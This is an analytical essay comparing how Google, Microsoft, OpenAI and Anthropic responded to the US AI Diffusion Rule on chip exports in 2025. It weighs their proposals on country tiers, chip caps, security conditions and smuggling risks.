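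The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) told BIS in a formal comment on 9 May that it was concerned about the rule, and argued that Europe and the United States relied on each other's strengths. This offers some support to the rule's defenders, because the technology industry abroad might have welcomed the rule if foreign providers had expected to win customers from American ones. The support is only weak, because companies that needed American chips had reason to dislike the rule whatever it did to competition among cloud providers.

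Google's complaint and the defenders' reply can both be correct. Google was worse off under the rule than it had been without it, but it could still have been better off than most foreign rivals. An American provider might have won a larger share of the Indian market but sold less there, if the 7% limit stopped it from meeting demand.

In its filing, Google also called a potential shortage of new energy supply the core near-term constraint on building AI infrastructure. It cited a projection that AI data centers worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power in 2026 than in 2024, and judged America's grid and permitting processes inadequate. Google did not connect this to the percentage limits, but they would have made the shortage worse for a company with large plans abroad. A provider with 200,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 200,000 elsewhere would already have been at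 the 50% limit. If it could not get electricity for another American data center, it could not have added any chips abroad, even in a country with spare power.

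## Microsoft: keep the security conditions, remove the caps

Microsoft made a more specific request than Google did, asking the government to keep the rule's security conditions and remove its numerical limits on chips. Its later criticism can look like a reversal because it had sounded comfortable with the rule on the day BIS released it.

### Did Microsoft change its position?

Swanson's *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (2025), a New York Times report of 13 January, is the best source for the January remark. In it, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he expected the company to "comply fully with this rule's high security standards" while still supplying its customers worldwide. A TechCrunch article, republished as EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*, said only that Microsoft was confident it could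 "comply fully" with the rules, and contrasted this with Google's complaint. The shorter version makes Microsoft look more satisfied than it was, because it omits that Smith was referring to the security standards, which he never asked the government to drop.

In the second half of his January remark, Smith expected to meet his customers' needs under the rule, but by 27 February he was warning that customers in Tier 2 countries feared a shortage. Both statements could be true if Microsoft had room within the limits for the next few years and customers were worried about later years. But the tone had changed considerably by the February post, which called the rule, if left unchanged, a "gift" to China's AI sector.

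Microsoft's basic position predated both statements. In *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), published on 3 January, before BIS released the rule, Smith asked for an export policy that combined "strong security protection" for chips in trusted data centers with freedom for American companies to expand quickly and offer friendly countries "a reliable source of supply".

He now criticized the rule more openly. Nvidia had immediately called it "unprecedented and misguided," according to Swanson, while Microsoft waited more than six weeks. By then, asking for changes was safer and more likely to work, because Trump was in office and, as GeekWire noted, the Wall Street Journal had reported that his administration was considering changes.

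In the February post, Microsoft asked the government to remove the caps, simplify the rule and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. It also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve applications faster and catch smugglers. The third statement, *Winning the AI race*, was Smith's written testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 8 May, and it said less about the rule. Smith named the same nine Tier 2 countries as in February and asked the administration to revise the rule by "eliminating quantitative caps and retaining qualitative standards". He was more cautious about China, writing that it would "potentially" benefit. Unlike Oracle, he did not ask for the rule to be withdrawn in either document.

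Microsoft could comply with the rule and still want part of it removed, and its requests were consistent from January to May. The only real change was that Microsoft first expressed confidence that it could supply its customers and later warned that the rule was driving them away.

### Which parts would have stayed?

Smith wanted to keep what he called the "qualitative" parts of the rule, which covered how a data center was run, what happened to its chips and who could use them. He wanted to remove the "quantitative" parts, which limited how many chips a company or country could have. He did not go through the rule clause by clause, but his descriptions show which group most provisions belong to.

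| Provision | Would Microsoft have kept it? |
|---|---|
| Security standards for data centers | Yes |
| Checks against diversion | Yes |
| Restrictions on use by adversaries | Yes |
| BIS permission to train a controlled model in a Tier 2 country | Unclear |
| Limits of 50%, 25% and 7% for universal validated end users | No |
| Country cap and national allocations | No |
| Limit of about 1,700 H100-equivalents on small orders | Unclear |

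Microsoft was therefore defending some of the requirements that Oracle found most burdensome. Glueck had written that no data centers abroad met FedRAMP High. Microsoft wrote in January that it served customers around the world from data centers meeting the US government's "highest cyber and physical security standards". It did not name those standards, so its claim may not have contradicted Glueck's. But Microsoft evidently expected that it could meet the conditions.

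The caps and the security conditions are harder to separate than Smith's wording suggests, because BIS also used the caps to push companies into validated status. If BIS had deleted only the country cap, an Indonesian company without that status could have kept buying chips under ordinary licenses, with BIS presuming approval no matter how many it already had. The company would then have had much less reason to accept the security conditions.

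Smith presumably did not want that, since he praised the conditions for preventing shipments to buyers that did not meet the standards. To get that result without a country cap, BIS would have had to require certification for every large order and decide how many chips made an order large. It could have used the limit in the small-order exception. Microsoft's proposal therefore needed at least one numerical threshold, but that threshold would have determined which buyers needed certification rather than how many chips a certified buyer could have.

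### The argument from customer confidence

Smith wrote that a business needs its customers to be confident that they can buy the computing capacity they will need in the future. Customers who doubt this will look for another supplier before any shortage occurs, so his argument against the caps applied even if Microsoft had not reached them.

If Microsoft had two million H100-equivalents worldwide, the 7% limit would have allowed it 140,000 in India. An Indian bank that needed a few thousand in 2025 could easily have had them. But if the bank expected to need 20,000 by 2028, it could not have known how much of the 140,000 other customers would have taken by then, or whether Microsoft would grow enough elsewhere to raise that number. Since switching later would be expensive, the bank might reasonably have chosen a different provider from the start.

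This is a better argument than Google's general complaint about burdens, because it explains how a limit could do harm before anyone reached it. It also has some support in law, since the statute behind US export controls requires the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", as the bureau acknowledged when it published the diffusion rule.

Smith offered little evidence that customers were leaving. The February post names no customer that had delayed a purchase or chosen a competitor. He did write that the leaders of partners like Poland were asking why their countries were in Tier 2, which is evidence of diplomatic irritation. Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) quoted him as saying that Beijing was using the rule to argue that countries "can't rely on the US", but attributed the remark to the February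 post, which does not contain it. The remark also doesn't show that anyone accepted Beijing's argument.

Later events support part of the argument. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models worldwide over a cybersecurity risk. European politicians across the political spectrum cited this as proof that relying on American technology is dangerous. Smith thought the government was right to act on the risk, but said foreign customers would not buy without "certainty of supply, continuity of supply".

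So governments do react when they doubt American supply. But the doubt in 2026 came from a security decision, made under the kind of power that Smith wanted the government to keep, and there was no cap at the time. Under his version of the AI Diffusion Rule, a customer in India would not have faced the 7% limit, but BIS could still have refused or withdrawn approval for the customer's provider. A published limit is in some ways easier to plan around than an official's judgment. The political reaction in 2026 was also a push for domestic models and infrastructure, whereas Smith had expected Tier 2 countries to turn to China. He wrote in February 2025 that it was "obvious" where they would turn, based largely on Huawei's earlier success in selling telecommunications equipment.

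### The $80 billion and the Polish data centers

Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. Smith wrote that continuing to invest at this level depended in important part on selling services abroad, and that the company needed data centers near foreign customers for those services to respond quickly.

The figure shows how much was at stake, but not what the rule would have changed. On 3 January, before BIS released the rule, Microsoft had announced about the same sum as its plan for the 2025 fiscal year. Smith did not say how much of the company's revenue came from Tier 2 countries or how much it expected to lose, so nobody can calculate from his figures how far investment in the United States would have fallen.

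Smith's own testimony also makes it doubtful that money was the main constraint on building data centers in the United States. He told the Senate that a shortage of skilled workers, such as electricians and pipefitters, was perhaps the single biggest challenge. He estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade, and asked for faster permits and a better electrical grid. If Microsoft could not find enough electricians, extra revenue from India would not have let it build much faster in Virginia.

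Smith's other example was Poland, where he and Prime Minister Donald Tusk had just announced a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centers. He pointed out that workers in Indiana were making electrical generators for the project. This is a fair illustration of how a data center abroad can create business for American manufacturers, though he didn't say how much the generators were worth.

The Polish expansion is weak evidence that the caps were too tight. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, estimate that a cluster equal to a whole country cap, about 50,000 H100-equivalents, would cost around $1 billion. At that price, $700 million would have bought at most about 35,000, even if Microsoft had spent nothing on buildings or generators. Under the 7% limit, a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could have placed that many in one Tier 2 country.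 Microsoft was probably well above that size, since a quarter of its $80 billion would have bought a million at the same price. Unless it already had many chips in Poland, the rule would have allowed the expansion.

Malaysia would have been a better example. Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centers, found that Microsoft's planned investments there would take it "right up against the line". Smith left Malaysia off his list of Tier 2 countries in both February and May. Patel and colleagues also found that all the major American cloud companies would stay well above the required 50% share in the United States for the next few years, and safely above 75% in Tier 1 as a whole. If so, the 7% limit for a single country was the one that mattered to Microsoft.

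### Would frontier computing have stayed in the United States?

Besides preventing diversion, the rule was aimed at "keeping frontier training at home", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule. Swanson writes that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the infrastructure for training the most advanced models would be in the United States or closely allied countries, so that it would not move offshore as chip and battery production had.

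Security conditions alone cannot limit how much computing power American companies move abroad, because inspectors check each data center separately. If the companies built ten very large sites in the Gulf and each one passed its audit, they would have met every condition while moving much of their computing power there.

How much this weakens Microsoft's proposal depends on the government's main goal. In Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, later described that goal as getting as much of the world's AI computing power as possible into "data centers that we trust". Microsoft's conditions could have served that goal well, but they would have done less for Sullivan's, since a secure data center can still be in what he considered the wrong country.

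Restrictions on training could have closed part of the gap. The rule required a validated end user to get BIS's permission before training a controlled model in a Tier 2 country, whatever its share of chips there. Keeping that requirement while removing the caps would have let Microsoft build large sites in India for running finished models, and BIS could still have kept frontier training in Tier 1. But it is unclear whether Microsoft wanted to keep the requirement. Smith supported "AI use restrictions" but described them as a way to stop adversaries from using advanced AI, and that purpose doesn't cover an American company training its own model in India.

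The requirement would also have been harder to enforce than a limit on chips. An owner can switch a large cluster from running models to training them much faster than it can build a new one. Without a cap, BIS would have relied on companies to report how they used such clusters, and on later administrations to keep refusing permission.

Companies might have kept most of their computing power at home anyway. The forecast by Patel and colleagues suggests that they would have done so for a few years, and Microsoft wrote that the "solid majority" of its own would remain in the United States. The longer term was less certain. CSIS expected data centers to move toward places with cheap power, financial incentives and few obstacles to construction. In Brazil, one developer was planning a 4.75-gigawatt campus beside a substation with plenty of unused wind and hydroelectric power. The shortage of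 electricians and the slow permits that Smith described to the Senate would have made such places more attractive.

Microsoft could have answered this objection by accepting the 50% limit and asking only for the removal of the 7% limit. The 50% limit would have constrained it little, because it expected to keep most of its computing power in the United States anyway, and removing the 7% limit would have freed it to expand in Malaysia. Smith did not discuss that option. A later draft US rule took another approach to very large sites. According to a news report reposted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, the draft would have required a host government to give strict security promises and make "matching" investments in American AI if one company was to own more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (roughly 760,000 H100-equivalents) in that country. The draft did not specify how large those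 investments had to be.

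## OpenAI: keep three tiers, move more countries into the first

Microsoft wanted friendly countries out of the second tier and the caps abolished. OpenAI was willing to keep ranking countries but wanted the government to rank them differently. Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs, set out the company's proposal in a filing on the AI Action Plan dated 13 March, the same day as Google's. He spent about three of its 15 pages on export controls (Lehane, 2025), while Google wrote two paragraphs about the rule.

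Lehane treated the subject as a question of sales and used two terms from business planning. The "total addressable market" was the whole world minus China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that would prefer to build AI "on democratic rails". In his view, the government's task was to get as many of the second group as possible to commit. He expected Beijing to compete for them by using its Belt and Road infrastructure program to press countries into adopting Chinese systems such as DeepSeek's. He cited Huawei as the precedent but named no country that had adopted DeepSeek's models under pressure.

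In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI had gone "full jingoism in the first paragraph". The export section is more practical than the opening and contains a proposal officials could have tried to apply.

### New tests for the tiers

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) quotes the two tests that BIS used for Tier 1. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

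| Tier | Test in the rule | Test OpenAI proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government has measures against diversion, and companies there would use advanced AI to further common security interests | American allies, and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a relatively low diversion risk |
| 2 | Any country not in Tier 1 or Tier 3 | Only countries with a history of failing to keep controlled chips and other American technology from Tier 3 |
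| 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | China and a small group of countries aligned with its Communist Party |

The rule gave every country a tier, because Tier 2 included all countries that were neither embargoed nor among the 18 allies BIS had chosen. OpenAI proposed an entry test for Tier 2, so a country with no record of diversion whose government declined to commit to democratic AI principles would not have belonged in any tier.

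The rule and OpenAI's proposal also relied on different evidence to place countries in Tier 2. According to Gibson Dunn, Washington believed that all Tier 2 governments had yet to adopt the kind of controls on chips and computing power that Tier 1 governments had. OpenAI's test would have been whether chips had already leaked. That is fairer to a country that has done nothing wrong, but a country with weak customs checks can have a clean record simply because smugglers have not used it yet. The low-risk test for Tier 1 could have excluded such a country, but the country would then have fit neither tier.

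In the filing, "democratic" describes how a country uses AI, not whether it holds elections, so a monarchy could have qualified. Lehane listed three principles: free competition, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within common technical standards, and no government use of AI to control citizens or coerce other states. He left it to the US government to set out the principles that countries would sign. He did not say whether a country's promise would be enough or whether someone would check that it complied.

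Lehane's summary also defines Tier 3 as China and the countries aligned with its ruling party, but two pages later he defines it as China and any other country under a US arms embargo. The second definition is almost the same as the rule's. The first would have left out countries like Haiti, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan rather than Beijing but is on the list of embargoed destinations in Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

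### What would have been looser

In its list of steps for Tier 1 countries, OpenAI asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) capped only countries outside Tier 1. Read literally, the request would change nothing for Tier 1 countries such as Japan and Germany, and its effect elsewhere would depend on which countries the government moved into Tier 1.

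Moving to Tier 1 would have greatly increased a country's access to chips. If BIS had moved India there and left the rest of the rule alone, an Indian company could have bought chips with a certificate instead of competing for part of the country cap. An American cloud company with universal status and a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have placed up to 500,000 in India, provided it had none in other foreign countries, because only the 50% limit would still have applied. With India in Tier 2, the company could have placed at most 70,000 there.

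Moving more countries into Tier 1 would also have mattered to OpenAI as a developer of closed models, because the rule's control on model weights fell mainly on recipients based outside that tier. Lehane doubted that the government needed this control, writing of "controls on model weights—if any", and wanted any such controls balanced against the spread of American models. OpenAI's January policy paper, *AI in America*, similarly asked for export policies that would let developers securely share frontier models with allies and partner nations.

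The proposal is less clear about the cap in countries that would have stayed in Tier 2. Lehane introduced his proposals for them with "in addition to the steps above", which could include the request to end country caps. He also wanted "stronger controls" on exports to these countries. Specifically, he suggested letting a Tier 2 buyer import advanced chips if it met the Tier 1 security requirements and added further safeguards against diversion. He did not specify a quantity, so a buyer that qualified might have faced no limit. He also did not say whether the old cap would remain for buyers that did not qualify.

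OpenAI also wanted to loosen the rule by giving countries a way out of Tier 2. Under the rule, an arrangement between governments could only double a Tier 2 country's cap. The White House said these arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. Lehane wanted a transparent process for judging when a country was ready for Tier 1, and American help with its security programs in the meantime. That would have given a government more reason to improve its customs checks, since reaching Tier 1 would have removed the cap altogether. He proposed no deadline for a decision and no procedure for demoting a country that later let chips through.

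Lehane also wanted to keep at least one of the rule's exceptions, for advanced compute manufacturing. The exception let private companies outside Tier 3 receive controlled chips without a license to develop, produce or store chips and related hardware, but not to train AI models. He valued it because it protected supply chains and technical work with allies. He called it an existing exception, although BIS had created it in the diffusion rule itself.

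### What would have been tighter

The rule restricted Chinese equipment for validated end users. OpenAI went further and asked the government to coordinate "global bans" on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei's chips. It also suggested banning Chinese-made equipment from Tier 1 data centers, along with AI models that violated users' privacy or created security risks.

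This would have affected countries that the rule barely restricted. A German company buying chips under the exception for allies did not have to promise anything about the other equipment in its building. A newly promoted country could have faced higher costs. CSIS found that many Tier 2 countries had built Chinese networking equipment into their infrastructure because it was cheap, and that replacing it would be complex and costly. Under OpenAI's proposal, such a country would have gained unlimited access to American chips but given up the right to buy Chinese ones.

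Lehane also suggested that companies headquartered in Tier 1 should keep corporate control of data centers in Tier 2. A buyer in Tier 2 would have had to meet the same requirements. Read strictly, this would have barred the Emirati company G42 from owning and controlling a large data center at home for as long as the UAE stayed in Tier 2. The rule was less restrictive, because G42 could have applied for national approval. OpenAI's version would have favored American companies more than the rule did, since local firms in Tier 2 would have needed a Tier 1 partner to control the data center.

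The additional safeguards for Tier 2 included "hardware-enabled mechanisms", meaning security features built into the chips or servers. Elsewhere in the filing, Lehane called for partnerships to "rapidly mature, scale, and commercialize" these mechanisms, so he evidently thought they were not ready. If the government had required them immediately, buyers in Tier 2 would have had to wait for the technology.

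For Tier 3, OpenAI wanted to keep the existing controls and suggested extending them to chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it according to how well each attempt scores. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. How well a chip handles inference depends heavily on its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can move data in and out of memory, so a chip that calculates too slowly to fall under the strictest controls can still be useful. According to Covington, BIS already required companies to report memory bandwidth when they used an exception to ship certain less restricted chips to Tier 3. OpenAI's proposal could have turned that reporting requirement into a limit, but Lehane did not suggest where to set it.

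He also suggested controlling the components used to make advanced chips and data centers. He did not say which components he meant, and data centers contain much ordinary industrial equipment, such as transformers and cooling systems.

In one place Lehane went further and wrote that Tier 3 countries would be "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems". The rule did not ban access, which would have required American developers to identify and block users in every Tier 3 country. Lehane may not have meant it literally, because in his later, more detailed passage he mentions only export controls.

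### Poland, India, Singapore and the UAE

Poland is the easiest case of the four because it belongs to NATO. Lehane wrote that Tier 1 should include "American allies" and, separately, other countries that showed commitment and low risk. If allies did not have to pass those tests, Poland would have moved up, along with the 18 other NATO members the rule had put in Tier 2, including Hungary and Turkey. But CSIS wrote that American officials had flagged close partners in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. If allies also had to pass the diversion test, officials would have had to decide whether a suspected risk was enough to keep Poland in Tier 2, when the test for that tier was a history of failing to prevent diversion.

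India, though a democracy, might have had no clear tier under OpenAI's proposal. It is not a treaty ally of the United States, and CSIS attributed its place in the rule's Tier 2 to a tradition of nonalignment rather than to smuggling. India would not have met OpenAI's test for Tier 2 unless officials could show a history of diversion. But it would not have qualified for Tier 1 until it committed to principles set out in Washington, which its tradition of nonalignment might have made it reluctant to do.

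Singapore's tier would have depended on how officials read the word "history". Gibson Dunn counted it among the close American partners left in Tier 2, but CSIS said partners in Southeast Asia had also been flagged as diversion risks. Lehane did not say how many cases would count as a history, or whether a government would have failed if a trader re-exported chips without breaking local law. He also included chips "used by" Tier 3 countries, which might cover Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad without smuggling chips into China. That reading would have been a problem for Malaysia, where, according to CSIS, TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity by 2027.

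The UAE is the hardest case. The United States began requiring licenses for chips going there in 2023 because of the UAE's ties with China, according to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Winter-Levy, 2025). American officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting computing power in countries like the UAE or building data centers through shell companies. Washington granted some licenses after months of negotiation, in which G42 agreed to divest from Chinese firms and remove its Huawei equipment.

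An official could have cited this episode as a reason to keep the UAE in Tier 2, or as proof that the UAE had fixed the problem and deserved promotion. The episode does not settle even the Tier 2 test, because worries about access are not a record of diversion. The democratic test is no easier to apply, because it would have required a political judgment about whether the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, could credibly promise not to use AI to control its citizens. OpenAI announced a large data center there in May 2025, but its proposal allowed exports to approved buyers in Tier 2 as well, so the announcement does not show which tier it had in mind for the UAE.

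Under these tests, only Poland's status is fairly clear, and only if being an ally is enough to qualify. Officials would have had to decide the other three case by case, so a customer in India or Singapore would have found it as hard as before to predict how many American chips its country could get. A published list would have solved that problem, but OpenAI did not offer one.

### "OpenAI for Countries"

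On 7 May, eight weeks after the filing, OpenAI began to offer governments the kind of partnership that Lehane had wanted American policy to encourage. OpenAI (2025) announced "OpenAI for Countries" as part of Stargate, its American data center project with Oracle and SoftBank, and set a goal of ten projects with individual countries or regions in the first phase. OpenAI would help each partner build data centers at home, adapt ChatGPT to the local language and culture, and raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate's expansion. Lehane had made a similar suggestion in March, that the government use foreign interest in American AI to attract investment to the United States.

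Lehane told Axios (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025) that there was a window to get "a large portion of the world" building on democratic AI. OpenAI's announcement again defined democratic AI by free competition, users' freedom and limits on government control. OpenAI promised to coordinate with the US government and keep improving security, but it did not mention tiers or require partners to have a clean record on diversion. The announcement invited governments that "would prefer" to build on democratic AI, a much easier condition to meet than the one in OpenAI's filing.

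The rule would have complicated some of these projects. If a local company owned a large data center in a Tier 2 country and an American company ran it, both would have needed national approval for that country. Moving the country into Tier 1 would have removed that requirement. On 28 May, after BIS had announced that it would rescind the rule, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promoted the program at a forum for Southeast Asian and Gulf states, none of which had been in Tier 1. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, questioned whether the countries OpenAI hoped to help could afford it.

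### Did OpenAI comment on the rule itself?

There is no known formal comment from OpenAI on the rule, though the BIS docket record does not name the companies that commented. OpenAI's March filing went to the White House science office, and OpenAI (2025) summarized its request as "updates to the AI diffusion rule". Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025) reports that OpenAI called for countries to align their copyright rules in a later consultation on a government program to promote AI exports.

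OpenAI could have used a comment to BIS to say which countries should move up to Tier 1, what counts as a history of diversion, and whether Tier 2 should keep its cap. Without such a comment, officials who liked OpenAI's approach would have had to answer those questions themselves before amending the rule.

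## Anthropic: keep the rule and tighten it

Of the six companies, only Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked the government to enforce the rule on schedule and make parts of it stricter. In its comment of 29 April 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "strongly supports" the rule and that any changes should make it better at limiting China's access to computing power.

Several of its requests appear almost word for word in a filing on the AI Action Plan that Anthropic (2025) sent to the White House on 6 March. The request not to delay the rule was new in April, when the compliance deadline was 16 days away and the new administration was known to be considering changes.

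### The case against a pause

Anthropic began with scaling laws, the observed relationship between a model's performance, its size, and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Developers had doubled the computing power used to train notable models about every six months since 2010. If that continued, a country without enough chips could not build the best models, however good its researchers were.

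Anthropic expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on their own for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment. It wrote that the first nation to develop such systems would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", and that these systems could be only 18 to 36 months away. If the shorter estimate was right, a six-month delay to the rule would have used up a third of the remaining time.

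Anthropic then argued that China was short of chips. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Only about 20% of the older Ascend 910B chips came off the production line without defects. Anthropic also cited the research group Epoch AI, which had found that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training computing power fivefold each year and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training computing power grows more than fourfold in three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip embargo as his company's main constraint.

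Anthropic wrote that by 2027, countries using older chips could face training costs ten times higher. It also wrote that chips double in power about every two years. At that pace, a tenfold gap takes six to seven years to open, so the figure implies a comparison with chips from about 2020.

All this makes a good case for keeping advanced chips out of China, but earlier rules already did that, and even Oracle supported them. The AI Diffusion Rule added controls on the rest of the world, so Anthropic's argument for it depends on how many chips, or how much rented computing power, Chinese developers were getting through other countries. DeepSeek is an awkward example of this, because Anthropic wrote in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published the day after its comment, that Chinese developers like DeepSeek had made progress "using chips obtained before export controls went into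 effect". Limits on Malaysia or India could not have prevented those purchases.

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and its deadlines in place while working on amendments, whereas Oracle wanted it to withdraw the rule and start again. Anthropic feared that Chinese firms would use a pause to stockpile chips. It wrote that they were already stockpiling ahead of 15 May, but gave no source. Its examples concerned other products. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, a chip Nvidia made for sale in China, before the United States restricted it in April 2025, and they had bought much more chipmaking equipment in 2023 than in 2022.

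These examples show that Chinese companies buy early when they expect a ban. But these companies could order the H20 openly, and the AI Diffusion Rule did not cover it. To stockpile chips covered by the rule, they would have needed a buyer abroad to pass them on illegally. Anthropic's fear was still reasonable, because under the existing controls a front company in India with no visible Chinese parent could buy any number of advanced chips without a license. The rule was due to end that on 15 May.

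### What Anthropic asked for

| Subject | The rule as published | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders from Tier 2 | No license needed up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer per year | A lower limit, which officials would choose |
| Large data centers in countries with a high risk of smuggling | No agreement with the host government needed if the owner had universal status | An agreement before the country hosts data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies |
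| Tier 2 countries with good security | The country cap could double | A way to move tiers and get more chips |
| Enforcement | No new money | More funding and monitoring resources for BIS |
| Nvidia's H20 (March filing only) | Not covered | Control it |

A country that signed the proposed agreement would have had to align its export controls with U.S. controls, act against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. In April, Anthropic added a requirement to address remote access, in which Chinese customers rent computing power over the internet.

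The 50,000 threshold is close to the ordinary country cap, and BIS already required assurances from a government before raising its country's cap, so the condition would have changed little for buyers using ordinary licenses. It would have mattered more to American cloud companies with universal status. A company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia under its own approval. Under Anthropic's proposal, if the US government considered Malaysia high-risk, the Malaysian government would have had to sign an agreement first.

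Anthropic did not name any high-risk countries or make clear whether the 50,000-chip figure applied to a single data center or to all those in a country. Anthropic also set the figure in chips rather than computing power. Fifty thousand of Nvidia's later GB300 chips supply about as much computing power as 190,000 H100s, so the condition would have loosened with every generation unless officials kept lowering the number.

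Anthropic also wanted to loosen the rule for some countries. In April, it suggested letting Tier 2 countries with "robust and established" data center security and technology controls move tiers and obtain more chips. An agreement against smuggling would be one way to qualify. In March, Anthropic had presented such agreements only as a requirement. OpenAI also wanted to give countries a way out of Tier 2, but asked them to commit to democratic AI principles. Anthropic's test was about security alone, which would have made it easier for a monarchy like the United Arab Emirates to pass. Anthropic did not say how many more chips a country would get or who would judge its security.

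Anthropic's March request to restrict the H20 was more specific than most. The chip was worse than the H100 for a model's initial training but very good at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in large amounts. A week later, OpenAI asked for controls on this kind of chip without naming one. In April, the government had just restricted the H20, so Anthropic praised the decision instead of repeating its request.

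In both documents, Anthropic also supported export restrictions on "certain model weights", without saying which. In March it argued that the theft of even one leading model could significantly harm the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get the product of computing power that the controls were meant to withhold. Anthropic therefore asked the government to share intelligence about such threats with AI developers and to write security standards for the clusters on which they train and run models.

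### Thirty buyers and 51,000 chips

The country cap did not cover orders within the small-order exception. Anthropic estimated that an order at the exception's limit was worth about $40 million, and warned in its post that smugglers could make "multiple purchases just under this limit to avoid scrutiny".

A single buyer could not have done this, even through subsidiaries or several sellers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, purchases from all sellers in a calendar year count toward one limit.

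The warning does apply to buyers with different owners, or with owners who look different on paper. Suppose a smuggler controls 30 companies registered to 30 people, and each orders 1,699 H100s:

- Together they obtain 30 × 1,699 = 50,970 chips without a license, slightly more than the whole country cap.
- At Anthropic's price, the chips cost about $1.2 billion.
- The allowance renews every January, so the same 30 companies could obtain about 153,000 chips from 2025 through 2027, while the country cap stays at about 50,000 for all three years.

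Anthropic wrote that such orders could "proceed without review". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to approve them, but it would have heard about them. The exporter had to send BIS each buyer's certificate within 30 days of shipping and notify it before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100-equivalents. Thirty unknown companies that each bought almost exactly the maximum would have left an obvious pattern in those notices. However, the exception did not require the exporter to wait for an answer, so the chips could have left before anyone noticed.

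Lowering the limit would have made the scheme more work. The smuggler would have needed more than 100 companies to get the same number of chips with a limit of 500, and about 500 companies with a limit of 100. Each additional company would have increased the chance of attracting an investigator. But a lower limit would also have affected honest buyers. With a limit of 500, a university in Chile that wanted 600 chips would have needed a license, and its purchase would have counted against Chile's cap.

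Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off but proposed no figure. It wanted the four members of the End-User Review Committee to choose one. This interagency group also rules on the validated end user program and the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign organizations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*. It was reasonable to leave the number to officials who could see confidential information about smuggling. But the request is hard to evaluate without a number, since a limit of 1,600 would have satisfied it and changed almost nothing.

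BIS could also have kept the limit and required exporters to give a few weeks' notice before shipping a large order to a first-time buyer. That would have caused less trouble for universities and given BIS time to check the order. It would have worked only if BIS had enough staff to read the notices, so Anthropic's request for more enforcement funding, which Google and Microsoft also made, probably mattered more than the exact limit.

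### Nvidia's "tall tales"

To illustrate the smuggling problem, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia replied on 1 May in a statement to CNBC, quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. A spokesperson said American firms should focus on innovation rather than "tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" are smuggled in these ways. Fortune described the statement as a public rebuke of Anthropic for seeking tighter controls.

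The incidents did happen, but the pregnancy case had nothing to do with AI chips. Anthropic's footnote cites an article whose headline identifies the goods as Intel Alder Lake CPUs, which are ordinary processors for personal computers. Chinese customs officers found 202 of them and nine iPhones under a woman's fake silicone belly as she crossed from Macau to the mainland city of Zhuhai, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. The AI Diffusion Rule put Macau in Tier 3 along with China, so even smuggling AI chips on this route would not have shown how they leak out of Tier 2.

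The lobster case is slightly better evidence. Webull describes it as a 2023 seizure in Hong Kong of computer display cards from a lobster shipment, and the headline in Anthropic's footnote identifies them as Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia makes GPUs for video games as well as for data centers, so neither description shows that these were export-controlled. Nvidia was right that nobody supplies a large AI cluster this way. But it was wrong to call the stories tall tales, and its statement didn't address Anthropic's main claim, which was about shell companies.

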